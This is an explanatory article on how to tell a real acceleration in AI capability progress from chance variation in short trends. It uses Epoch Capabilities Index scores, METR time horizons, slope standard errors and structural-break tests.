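# Telling a real change in the pace of AI progress from chance variation in short trends

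## What is being measured when people say AI progress has sped up?

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which new AI models outdo older ones on tests of ability. Researchers estimate it by scoring many models on comparable tests, plotting each score against the model's release date and measuring the steepness of a line drawn through the points. People also extend the line to forecast how the next models will score, so it matters if new points start to land above or below it.

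On October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a widely used index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied below them at 166. Nineteen days later, the newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It is hard to tell whether the pace has changed or a few good releases happened to land close together without knowing what a score like 174 means and what "faster" would mean on that scale.

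### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The number in the newsletters is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI gives each model by combining results from 41 benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored from 0 to 100%. One benchmark alone cannot track progress over a long period, because it only separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, gives the example of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

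The index gets around this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI compares the method to chess ratings, where players have a rating and chess puzzles have one too. Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

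and it traces an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI works through two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a steepness of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a steepness of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. The difficulty belongs to the benchmark as a whole, since the method uses average scores and ignores results on single questions.

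The fit has to estimate C, D and α from a table of scores, which is possible because many models have taken several of the same tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 0.14, and model X scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second. By the formula, the second benchmark is about 10 points harder. Now suppose model Y, which has only taken the second, scores 80% on it. That puts Y about 10 points above X and implies that Y would get about 94% on the first. Epoch estimates the values for all models and benchmarks at once. Since the change announced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the result for each model is a range of plausible values, and the published score is the mean of that range.

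Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It intends the scale to be linear, so that in theory a gain from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. It cautions that a slope in points per year is meaningful only in comparison with other slopes. The fit uses no release dates, so if scores rise in a straight line over time, that pattern does not come from the method.

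### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the other widely used series. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no usable human time, it relies on an estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve of the model's success against task length:

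chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 (in natural logarithms) would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be half an hour. In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

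METR's curve has the same S-shape as the one in the ECI, but METR measures a task's difficulty by timing human workers on it. METR also fits each model's curve separately, so one model's results don't affect another's horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI system can work alone. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

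The January 2026 version of METR's measurements, *Time Horizon 1.1*, uses 228 tasks. METR revised the measurements again in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

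### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings. On a linear axis, the early models would all be too close to zero to tell apart. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two.

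A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every six months runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 hours. It gains one hour in the first half-year and eight hours in the fourth, so it curves sharply upward on an ordinary axis. Counted in doublings, the same series is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a straight line with a slope of two doublings a year. At three doublings a year, the line would be steeper and the doubling time would be four months.

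On the usual definition, progress in the time horizon accelerates only when the doubling time shortens, which makes the line on a logarithmic plot steeper. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "acceleration". If the horizon grows by eight hours in the time it once took to grow by one, users may well feel that progress is speeding up, even though the doubling time hasn't changed. The ECI needs no logarithm because its scale is already meant to be linear in capability. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line in the ECI roughly matched a straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon.

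This defines "steady" progress as doubling at a constant rate, a choice based partly on evidence and partly on convention. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But equal steps on a logarithmic axis need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

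### Which models get a point

Most published trends use only record-setting models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) counts a model only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. This rule excludes the many small, cheap models that were not built to lead the field, but it also excludes models that narrowly miss the record. In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 in June. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 in July and is therefore excluded, although the gap is under one point and the 90% interval around each score spans about six.

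The trend is the line that best fits the chosen points. Its slope is the rate of progress, in index points or doublings per year, and the distance from a point to the line is that point's residual. The window is the range of dates, or the set of releases, used in the fit.

### Four patterns that can follow a surprise

In this invented example, a new model sets a record on an index every two months. Over the first five releases, the underlying trend rises from 100 to 108, or 2 points per release and 12 a year. If that trend continues, releases 6, 7 and 8 should score 110, 112 and 114. The four series below show ways the scores could be higher. Values are rounded to whole points, and only the first series includes scatter.

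| Pattern | Release 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress with scatter | 99 | 103 | 108 | 112 | 113 | 115 | 118 | 121 |
| Level jump | 100 | 104 | 108 | 113 | 115 | 117 | 121 | 125 |
| Slope change | 100 | 104 | 108 | 111 | 114 | 117 | 123 | 129 |
| Continuous acceleration | 100 | 103 | 108 | 111 | 114 | 117 | 124 | 133 |

In the top row, the rate never changes. Three consecutive releases are a point or two above the line, and later ones fall back to it or slightly below.

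A level jump is a one-time gain after which progress continues at the old rate. Here, release 6 and every later release score 3 points higher than they would have without the jump. At 12 points a year, this puts them three months ahead of the old trend, and the lead stays at three months.

A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. Here, the series climbs 3 points per release instead of 2 after release 5, the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, which is 1.5 in this case. The lead over the old trend is 6 points after one year and 12 after two, so this change matters far more to a forecaster than the jump, even though the first reading after it was lower. A jump and a slope change can also happen together, and one of the curves that Epoch AI fits to real data allows for both.

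Under continuous acceleration, the pace increases throughout, with no breakpoint. The steps in the bottom row start at 1.5 points and grow by 0.3 points each time, so the curve bends from the first release, though too slightly to notice at first. A quadratic curve, y = a + bt + ct² with c above zero, has this form. Epoch also tries more extreme curves, including a hyperbolic one that reaches infinity on a finite date.

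At releases 6, 7 and 8, the slope change and the continuous acceleration give identical rounded scores: 111, 114 and 117. The level jump gives 113, 115 and 117, so the gap is at most 2 points and disappears by release 8. Real ECI scores for leading models have an error of 2 or 3 points either way, so six months after the surprise no one could tell the three histories apart by looking. By release 12, fourteen months after release 5, the three scores are 125, 129 and 133. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows the same problem in real data. It fits four differently shaped curves to METR's horizons, and the curves match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

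### Why points miss the line

Part of each model's distance from the trend line is error in measuring that model. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval is wide largely because the suite had few tasks long enough to test the model. An error specific to one model affects only that model's point. Errors that all models share, such as those from a batch of unusually easy tasks, tend to shift the whole line up or down, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the same contrast between the slope and individual horizons when allowing for uncertainty in the human times.

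Even with a perfect test, some models would still fall above the line and others below it, because companies aim at different skills and a single number averages over them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on a version of the ECI restricted to mathematics and 164 on one restricted to software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The two models might have ranked in a different order if the index had included more coding tests and fewer mathematics tests.

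Release dates also add noise, since companies choose when to release their models. In Epoch AI's series, OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by 2.0 points after 104 days. Then o3 beat Gemini by 2.4 points after 16 days. Those gains work out to yearly rates of about 7 points and 55 points. The frequency of releases also affects a series that tracks the best public model day by day. If the ability of models inside the labs rises by 1 point a month and a new one comes out every six months, the best public model lags the labs by 3 points on average. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average lag to half a point, so the public series rises 2.5 points above its old trend on average, even though the pace of research hasn't changed.

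The last source of variation is the persistent shock, a surprise that moves all later values too. For example, once one model has used a better training method, its successors can build on it, and the next surprise starts from the higher level. A level jump is a persistent shock large enough to stand out, but small ones may come with every release, and they accumulate. If each of twelve models has an independent measurement error of typically 1 point, the twelfth score is typically about 1 point off the trend line. If each model instead brings an independent persistent shock of the same size, the typical distance by the twelfth is the square root of 12, or about 3.5 points. Such a series can climb faster than its long-run average one year and slower the next, with no change in the process that produces it.

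## How precisely can a few months of releases fix the rate of progress?

Six months of releases usually provide about four points for a trend line. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, the lead on the ECI changed 17 times and the median leader led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. How far the slope of a line through four points may be from the underlying rate depends on how much the points scatter, how long the window is and whether deviations from the trend persist.

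### The standard error of a slope

Suppose history could run again with the same underlying rate of progress but fresh scatter. The fitted slope would come out a little different each time, and its standard error is the typical size of those differences. For an ordinary least-squares line, Sowiso's *Formulas, Statistical Tables and R Commands* gives it as

standard error of the slope = s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

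Here tᵢ is the release date of each model and t̄ is the average date. The spread of the residuals, s, is

s = √(Σeᵢ² / (n − 2))

where eᵢ is a model's residual and n is the number of models. The division is by n − 2 because fitting the line already uses up two numbers, its level and its slope. A slope is therefore precise when the points lie close to the line or when their dates lie far apart.

Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models in its data of September 1, 2026, from o1-mini, which scored 136.64 in September 2024, to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 in June 2026. The best-fitting straight line through them rises 14.2 points a year. The squared residuals add up to 14.7, so the residual standard deviation, s, is √(14.7 / 11), or 1.16 points. The squared distances of the dates from their average, in years, add up to 3.39. The standard error of the slope is therefore 1.16 /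 √3.39, or 0.63 points a year.

With 13 data points, a 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors either side of the estimate, which puts the rate between 12.8 and 15.6 points a year. This range is fairly narrow, but it required 21 months of data.

It is probably too tight, though. The formula estimates error only from scatter around the line, and some errors cause no scatter. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 with a 90% interval from 158.95 to 164.88, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. Several other recent models have intervals nearly as wide. If those errors were all independent, the recent points should scatter by more than the 1.16 points seen across the series, so the models probably share much of their error. Epoch AI fits all scores jointly, so a mistake about the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks can raise or lower all the strongest models together. The strongest models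 are also the most recent, so such a mistake tilts the line without moving any point far from it.

Epoch AI allows for this by refitting the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index. The resulting 90% band for a record-setting model released in June 2026 is 8 points wide, compared with 4.6 points when the textbook formula is applied to the 13 published scores alone.

### Longer windows

Let releases arrive at a steady k per year over a window of L years. The window then holds about kL releases, and the average squared distance of a date from the middle is about L²/12. Multiplying the two gives kL³/12 for the sum in the formula, so

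standard error of the slope ≈ s × √(12/k) / L^1.5

Doubling the length of the window makes the standard error of the estimated rate of progress 2.8 times smaller. Having twice as many releases accounts for a factor of 1.4, and spreading them over twice the time accounts for the other factor of 2. The standard error is therefore inversely proportional to the window's length raised to the power of 1.5. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) derived the same power in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, where they studied how many years of ozone and ultraviolet readings a monitoring station needs before a trend shows.

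With the ECI's residual spread of 1.16, five evenly spaced releases in six months give a standard error of 2.9 points a year. Ten releases in the same six months reduce it only to 2.3, while ten over a full year reduce it to 1.1 and twenty over two years to 0.4. So an observer who sees three record-setting models in a month can learn a good deal about the level of AI ability that month, but very little about its rate of change.

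### When surprises persist

All of this assumes that each residual is independent of the one before, as with pure measurement error. If shocks persist, the series is a random walk with drift, where the drift is the underlying rate. In *Notes on the random walk model*, Nau points out that the natural estimate of the drift is the average step, which equals the slope of a straight line from the first point to the last because the points in between cancel out.

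The standard error of an average step is the spread of the steps divided by the square root of their number, so doubling the length of the window makes the error only 1.4 times smaller. Halving the error requires a window four times as long. If the releases instead had independent errors around a straight trend line, a window about 1.6 times as long would be enough.

The 13 reasoning records have 12 steps between them. The steps average 2.15 points with a standard deviation of 1.54, so the standard error of the average is 0.44 points per step. At 6.9 steps a year, that gives a rate of 14.9 points a year with a standard error of 3.1. The rate is close to the earlier figure, but its uncertainty is five times as large, even though both estimates use the same scores. It also depends more on the starting model. Starting with o1 instead of o1-mini lowers it to 13.4, while the slope of the fitted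 line drops only from 14.2 to 13.9.

Sometimes the drift is so small relative to the noise that we can't tell whether it is up or down. In a sample of exchange rates in *Simple forecasting models*, for example, the average daily change was a tenth of its standard error.

If shocks to the ECI persisted fully, neighboring residuals would be similar and would tend to stay on one side of the line for long stretches. The correlation between neighboring residuals in the 13 records is about 0.03, which favors independence. But a correlation estimated from 13 points has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so moderate persistence remains quite possible. Weatherhead and colleagues had the same difficulty in an ozone example. When they assumed two years of monthly readings for estimating the correlation, the estimated time the station would need to detect its trend ranged from 9 to 20 years.

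Their paper also covers the cases in between. If each residual has a correlation φ with the one before, the standard error grows by a factor of about √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)). For φ = 0.5 the factor is 1.7, which would raise the ECI's standard error from 0.63 to about 1.1 points a year. For φ = 0.8 the factor is 3, which would raise the error to 1.9. A reasonable reading of the long series is a rate near 14 points a year, with an uncertainty of one or two points, or more if the shocks persist fully.

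### Two windows, two rates

Using only part of the series could give a very different rate. The five records from March to October 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro through GPT-5 Pro) rise at 10.0 points a year. The five from November 2025 to April 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro through GPT-5.5 Pro) rise at 18.9 points a year, so the pace of progress appears to have nearly doubled.

With the whole series' residual spread of 1.16, the standard errors of the two slopes are 2.7 and 3.3. The two estimates are independent, so the standard error of their difference is √(2.7² + 3.3²) = 4.3. The gap of 8.9 points a year is 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of about 2. Using the spread within the two windows instead raises the gap to 2.7 standard errors, but it also raises the threshold to 2.4 because so few points remain to estimate the spread.

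So a test that ignored how the two windows were chosen would indicate an acceleration. But they were chosen after looking at the data. Thirteen records contain nine runs of five consecutive records, and there are ten ways to choose two runs that don't overlap. Of those ten pairs, this one has the largest difference. If chance alone would carry a pair fixed in advance past the test's threshold one time in twenty, it would carry the most extreme of ten pairs past it much more often. This is why statisticians have formal corrections for breakpoints chosen after looking at the data.

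A single straight line also fits the whole series well, accounting for 98% of the variation in the scores. GPT-5 Pro, the last model in the slow window, scored 2.2 points below that line, further from it than any other record. The next window starts 1.0 point below the line and ends 1.6 points above it. The weak GPT-5 Pro record therefore made progress look slower before it and faster after it, so the same low stretch adds to the difference between the two rates twice.

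The table gives two slopes for each possible starting record. The first uses that record and the next four, and the second uses all records from that one to June 2026. The number after each ± is one standard error, calculated with the spread of 1.16.

| First record in the window | Five records, points a year | All records to June 2026, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 14.4 ± 2.0 | 14.2 ± 0.6 |
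| o1, December 2024 | 11.4 ± 2.4 | 13.9 ± 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 10.0 ± 2.7 | 14.6 ± 0.9 |
| o3, April 2025 | 9.7 ± 2.4 | 14.6 ± 1.0 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 13.5 ± 2.8 | 15.8 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.0 ± 3.1 | 16.7 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 18.7 ± 3.5 | 18.3 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 18.9 ± 3.3 | 17.4 ± 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 16.7 ± 3.0 | 16.7 ± 3.0 |

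Rolling windows like those in the middle column are a popular way to display a changing rate, but they are easy to over-read. The slopes fall to 9.7 and then climb to 18.9. This looks like a smooth acceleration partly because adjacent windows share four of their five records, so one odd score shifts several slopes in a row the same way. Thirteen records allow only two non-overlapping windows of five. Each of the nine slopes is within two of its own standard errors of 14.2.

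### The pull of the first and last points

A record's influence on the slope is proportional to its distance in time from the mean date of the window. If a model's score rises by one point, the slope changes by (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)². Across the whole series, one extra point for Claude Fable 5, the last record, adds 0.2 points a year to the slope. In the fast window of five records, one extra point for the last record adds 1.9 points a year, and one for the middle record adds only 0.1.

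GPT-5.5 Pro is that last record. If its true score were at the bottom of its 90% interval and the other four scores were unchanged, the slope would be 13.6 points a year and there would be no speed-up to explain. If its true score were at the top, the slope would be 24.9. The first record, Gemini 3 Pro, matters nearly as much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used an earlier version of the index, gave it a score of 153.99, compared with 153.06 in the September data. That revision alone accounts for 1.6 of the 18.9 points a year.

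This is a problem for anyone following progress as it happens, because the model that makes people ask whether the pace has changed is always the last point in the trend. When Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, they noted that it was only one data point. It was also the one with the most leverage over any recent trend, and will remain so until another model sets a record.

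Climate researchers face the same problem with global temperature. Cook (2009) found no statistically significant trend from 1998 to 2008 but a strong warming trend from 1999 to 2008, because 1998 was exceptionally hot and starting with it lowered the fitted slope. The Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* notes that even a long series of random numbers can contain short-term trends, and that the temperature record since 1850 includes declines of 10 to 15 years within a clear long-term rise.

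GPT-5 Pro has the opposite effect on the ECI. It is the lowest point relative to the line, so starting the window with it, in October 2025, gives the highest slope in the right-hand column, 18.3. Starting one record later lowers the slope to 17.4.

A good defense against a misleading start date is to report the slope and its standard error for every reasonable one, as the right-hand column does. Start dates from September 2024 to April 2025 all give slopes between 13.9 and 14.6 points a year. Later start dates give higher slopes, but the standard errors grow just as quickly. A real speed-up in late 2025 would produce this pattern, but so could a weak record in October followed by ordinary ones. A writer who reported only the slope from the October start, 18.3 points a year, would be accurate but could still mislead readers. METR's doubling times also vary with the start date.

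Another check is to leave out one model at a time. Removing any one of the 13 records keeps the long slope between 13.8 and 14.6. The slope for March to October 2025 is much less stable, dropping to 7.7 without Gemini 2.5 Pro and rising to 12.8 without GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI used a similar check in its April 2026 study of acceleration, dropping observations or blocks of them to see whether a different curve would fit best.

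### A year of apparent stagnation

Short windows can make progress look stalled just as easily. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on release in March 2023, and the first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024, so the record rose by 0.3 points in nearly a year. Bogaart and colleagues reported that GPT-4's lead is by far the longest on the index. The next longest, held by o1, lasted little more than three months.

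An observer in early 2024 who extended that line would have expected a record of about 126.7 by September. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June and o1-mini reached 136.6 in September. The o1-mini score reflects the arrival of reasoning models, but non-reasoning models also rose above the plateau, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 134.3 in October.

A line through two points fits them exactly, so there are no residuals from which to estimate a standard error. The published intervals for the two scores allow a rough estimate instead. If the errors were independent, the rate over that year would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the data were compatible both with no progress and with the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models from 2023 to early 2025.

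Endpoints again explain much of the flat stretch. The window happened to begin with an unusually strong model, GPT-4, which is 3.2 points above Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, and end with a relatively weak record, Claude 3 Opus, which is 2.7 points below it. Counting only record-setting models also left out how quickly other companies were catching up. Meta's best score rose from 109.7 in February 2023 to 113.6 in July, and the new French company Mistral AI reached 118.0 in December.

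### The smallest speed-up that would show

We can also calculate how large a speed-up must be for a given amount of new data to reveal it. If we treat the old rate as exactly 14.2 points a year and fit a separate line to the new releases, the new slope counts as different under the usual test when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from the old one. A true change of exactly that size would be detected only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true change as above it. To be detected four times in five, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Weatherhead and colleagues use 3.3 to detect the trend nine times in ten.

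With five evenly spaced releases in six months, the standard error of the slope is 2.9 points a year. The smallest reliably detectable speed-up is then 8.2 points a year, a 58% increase to 22.4 points a year. With ten releases in a year, the smallest detectable speed-up falls to 3.2 points a year, or 23%. Including the uncertainty in the old slope raises these percentages slightly, to 59% and 26%. The last column below shows the same calculation for fully persistent shocks, using the spread of 1.54 points per step.

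| New releases | Smallest speed-up, independent errors | Smallest speed-up, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in six months | 58% | 121% |
| 10 in a year | 23% | 91% |
| 20 in two years | 8% | 66% |

If shocks persist, six months of data can reliably reveal a speed-up only if it more than doubles the pace, and two years of data only if it raises the pace by at least 66%. The 8% in the other column is too low because it leaves out uncertainty in the old slope. After two years, that uncertainty matters more than the new slope's, and including it raises the figure to 15%.

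The calculation also assumes that the residual spread is known and unchanged. If one had to estimate the spread from the five new releases alone, the smallest detectable speed-up would rise above 80%. The errors must follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a standard condition of the slope test listed in OnlineStatBook, and the observer must choose the window before seeing the scores.

Letting the new line start at its own level is cautious because it allows for a jump in level as well as a change in slope. An analyst who could rule out a jump and knew the old line exactly could treat every new point's distance from that line as evidence about the slope. The smallest detectable speed-up would then fall to about 33% with five releases and 12% with ten. Weatherhead and colleagues found a similar effect in environmental data, where a sudden shift in level, such as one from a new instrument,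 can increase the years needed to detect a trend by 50% or more. Analysts can seldom rule out a jump in AI progress, because new training methods can plausibly cause one.

Because the test has low sensitivity, failing to find a speed-up in half a year of results is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. If the rate rose by a third, from 14.2 to 18.9, the test would detect the change from five releases in six months only a little more than a third of the time. Slowdowns are just as hard to detect. The rate would have to fall from 14.2 to about 6, the pace of the non-reasoning models, for the test to detect the drop four times in five.

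Early reports of a faster pace will also tend to exaggerate the increase, even when the pace has risen and the test was done properly. With five releases, the estimated rate has to exceed the old one by at least 5.7 points a year, or 40%, to count as significant. If the true speed-up is 20%, any significant increase will therefore be at least twice the real one.

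## Which tests can tell a change of trend from chance?

Three releases in a row can easily land above the trend line by chance. If each release is equally likely to land above or below a line that never changes, a series of twelve contains such a streak 58% of the time. *Run Charts Revisited*, a simulation study of health care data, gives a stricter rule, which identifies a shift in a chart of 20 points when more than seven in a row fall on the same side of the median. The rule also requires more than seven in a chart of 12 points, but only six can lie on each side of the median, so it cannot detect a shift in a series that short.

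Counting streaks ignores the size of each miss. Tests that use the sizes extract more information from a short series, but they require assumptions about when the break happened, how the errors behave, or both.

### A breakpoint fixed in advance

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, is for an analyst who has a breakpoint in mind before looking at the scores. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the points before and after the breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the scatter that remains. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the statistic as

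F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

Here S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, n is the number of points and k is the number of coefficients in each line (two for a straight line).

For example, take twelve invented readings of the top score on an index, one every two months:

100, 101, 105, 106, 109, 109, 113, 113, 114, 117, 121, 124

Suppose a new training method came into use just after the eighth reading, and an analyst chose that breakpoint for this reason alone. A single line rises 2.0 points per reading and gives S₁ = 15.75. Separate lines rise 2.0 points per reading before the break and 3.4 after it, a slope ratio of 1.7, and give S₂ = 6.18. Then

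F = (9.57 / 2) / (6.18 / 8) = 6.2

If nothing has changed and the errors are independent and normal, F exceeds 4.46 one time in 20 and 6.2 one time in 42. The analyst has fair evidence of a change, but F alone doesn't show what kind. The second line is steeper than the first, but it also starts about 2 points below where the first would have been by then.

The result depends heavily on the date chosen for the breakpoint. If it is two readings earlier, F falls to 0.5. A misplaced breakpoint matters less in a long series. In simulated data with 200 points and a slope that tripled halfway through, Zivot got an F of 374 at the true breakpoint, and still got 11 with the breakpoint a quarter of the way through and 18 with it three quarters of the way through.

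Chow's forecast test can be used when there are too few new points to fit a separate line. It extends the old line and checks whether the new points fall further from it than the old scatter would explain. In the example, the last four readings give an F of 2.5, well below the 4.5 needed for significance. The test is less sensitive here than fitting a new line because it allows each of the four points to deviate separately, while a new line has only two coefficients.

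### Searching for the best breakpoint

Usually nobody has a date in mind, and the analyst tries them all. For the invented series, with at least three readings on each side, the results are:

| Last reading before the break | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 |

The largest value is still 6.2, but it is now much weaker evidence, because any of the seven values could have been this high by chance. The economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest statistic in 1960, but Donald Andrews published general thresholds for it only in 1993. Andrews (2003) recalculated them with 100,000 simulations in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The table compares the ordinary 5% threshold for a single date with his corrected ones. The thresholds apply to F multiplied by the number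 of coefficients that may change.

| Dates searched | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One date, chosen in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 9.13 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Analysts usually search the middle 70% of a series. For a line whose level and slope may both change, this nearly doubles the threshold, from 5.99 to 11.72. The invented series scores 12.4 on this scale, which exceeds the higher threshold.

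The table of thresholds is not suited to a short trend line. It is for long series, and as Hansen (2012) points out in *Structural Breaks*, it assumes that the regressors (the variables on the horizontal axis) behave the same way throughout the sample. Calendar time violates that assumption because it only ever increases. A trend line therefore needs its own thresholds, and for a short series the practical way to get them is simulation. Hansen also warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. In a regression for US economic growth with about 200 quarters of data, if there was no break, the probability of so large a statistic was 0.8% using the large-sample thresholds but 10.6% using a simulation fitted to the data.

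The error can be much larger with a time trend. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, examined a proposed break in the growth of US gross national product around the oil shock of 1973. He fitted an unbroken trend to 158 quarters of data, generated 1,000 artificial histories from it and calculated the F statistic for a break at every possible date in each. The textbook 5% threshold was 3.1, but the correct threshold for the largest F in a history was 10.2. An analyst who searched every date and used the textbook threshold would have found a false break in 98% of the histories. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for early 1950. Chance would produce a value that high 0.3% of the time according to the textbook calculation, but over 40% of the time after allowing for the search.

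Part of the difference came from persistence in GNP, which had already raised the threshold for a fixed date near the middle of the series to 5.5. But even with thresholds corrected for persistence, searching just the six years from 1973 to 1978 raised the rate of false breaks from the intended 5% to about 20%.

Christiano also pointed out that a researcher who tests only one date is still relying on a search if someone else suggested that date after looking at a chart. The same applies to any AI breakpoint that people proposed after seeing the scores.

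An analyst can roughly correct for multiple tests in a short series without simulation, because the chance that at least one of seven tests passes a threshold is at most seven times the chance for one test. In the invented series, the probability of a largest F of 6.2 or more is between 2.4% and 17%. The analyst would need an F of 9.8 to guarantee that the risk of a false alarm is below 5%. For the difference between the two slopes alone, the probability is between 0.9% and 6%. The same correction raises the probability of the gap between the two five-record ECI windows, chosen from ten possible pairs, from about 4% to as much as 36%.

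This protection makes real changes harder to find. With five new releases in six months, correcting for seven dates in this way raises the smallest reliably detectable speed-up from 58% to about 73%.

### Several breaks, and breaks near the end

A pace that rises and then returns to normal has two breaks, and a test for a single break can miss both. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for series with multiple breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their methods find the dates that minimize the total squared residuals, while requiring every segment to contain a minimum share of the data. They then compare the best fits with thresholds that account for having searched for the dates. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend first testing no breaks against any number up to a maximum, such as five, and only then testing whether one more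 break improves the fit. They also report that the usual justification for a popular shortcut, splitting a series at its strongest break and searching each part separately, fails for breaks in a linear trend.

With 13 records and at least four in each segment, there are only three ways to place two breaks. Fitting a line to each of the three segments would also take six coefficients. This series is too short to establish that the pace rose and then fell back, even if the chart suggests it.

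Forecasters care most about breaks near the end of a series, which are also the hardest to test. A search of only the middle 70% of the series skips them. Hansen describes an alternative that compares the misses of the last few points with those of every earlier block of the same length. With 13 records and a final block of three, there are only eight earlier blocks, and they overlap one another. If nothing had changed, the final block would still be the most extreme of the nine about one time in nine, so even ranking first would be modest evidence of a change.

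### Breaks and persistent shocks look alike

All the figures so far for the invented series assume independent errors. Under that assumption, the slopes before and after the eighth reading differ by 3.4 standard errors. If each shock instead carries over in full to all later readings, the analyst should compare the average change from one reading to the next, which is 1.9 points before the break and 3.3 after it. That difference is 1.4 standard errors, below the threshold of 2.3 for so few changes. So even for a break date chosen in advance, the test result depends on how long shocks last, which the series is too short to show.

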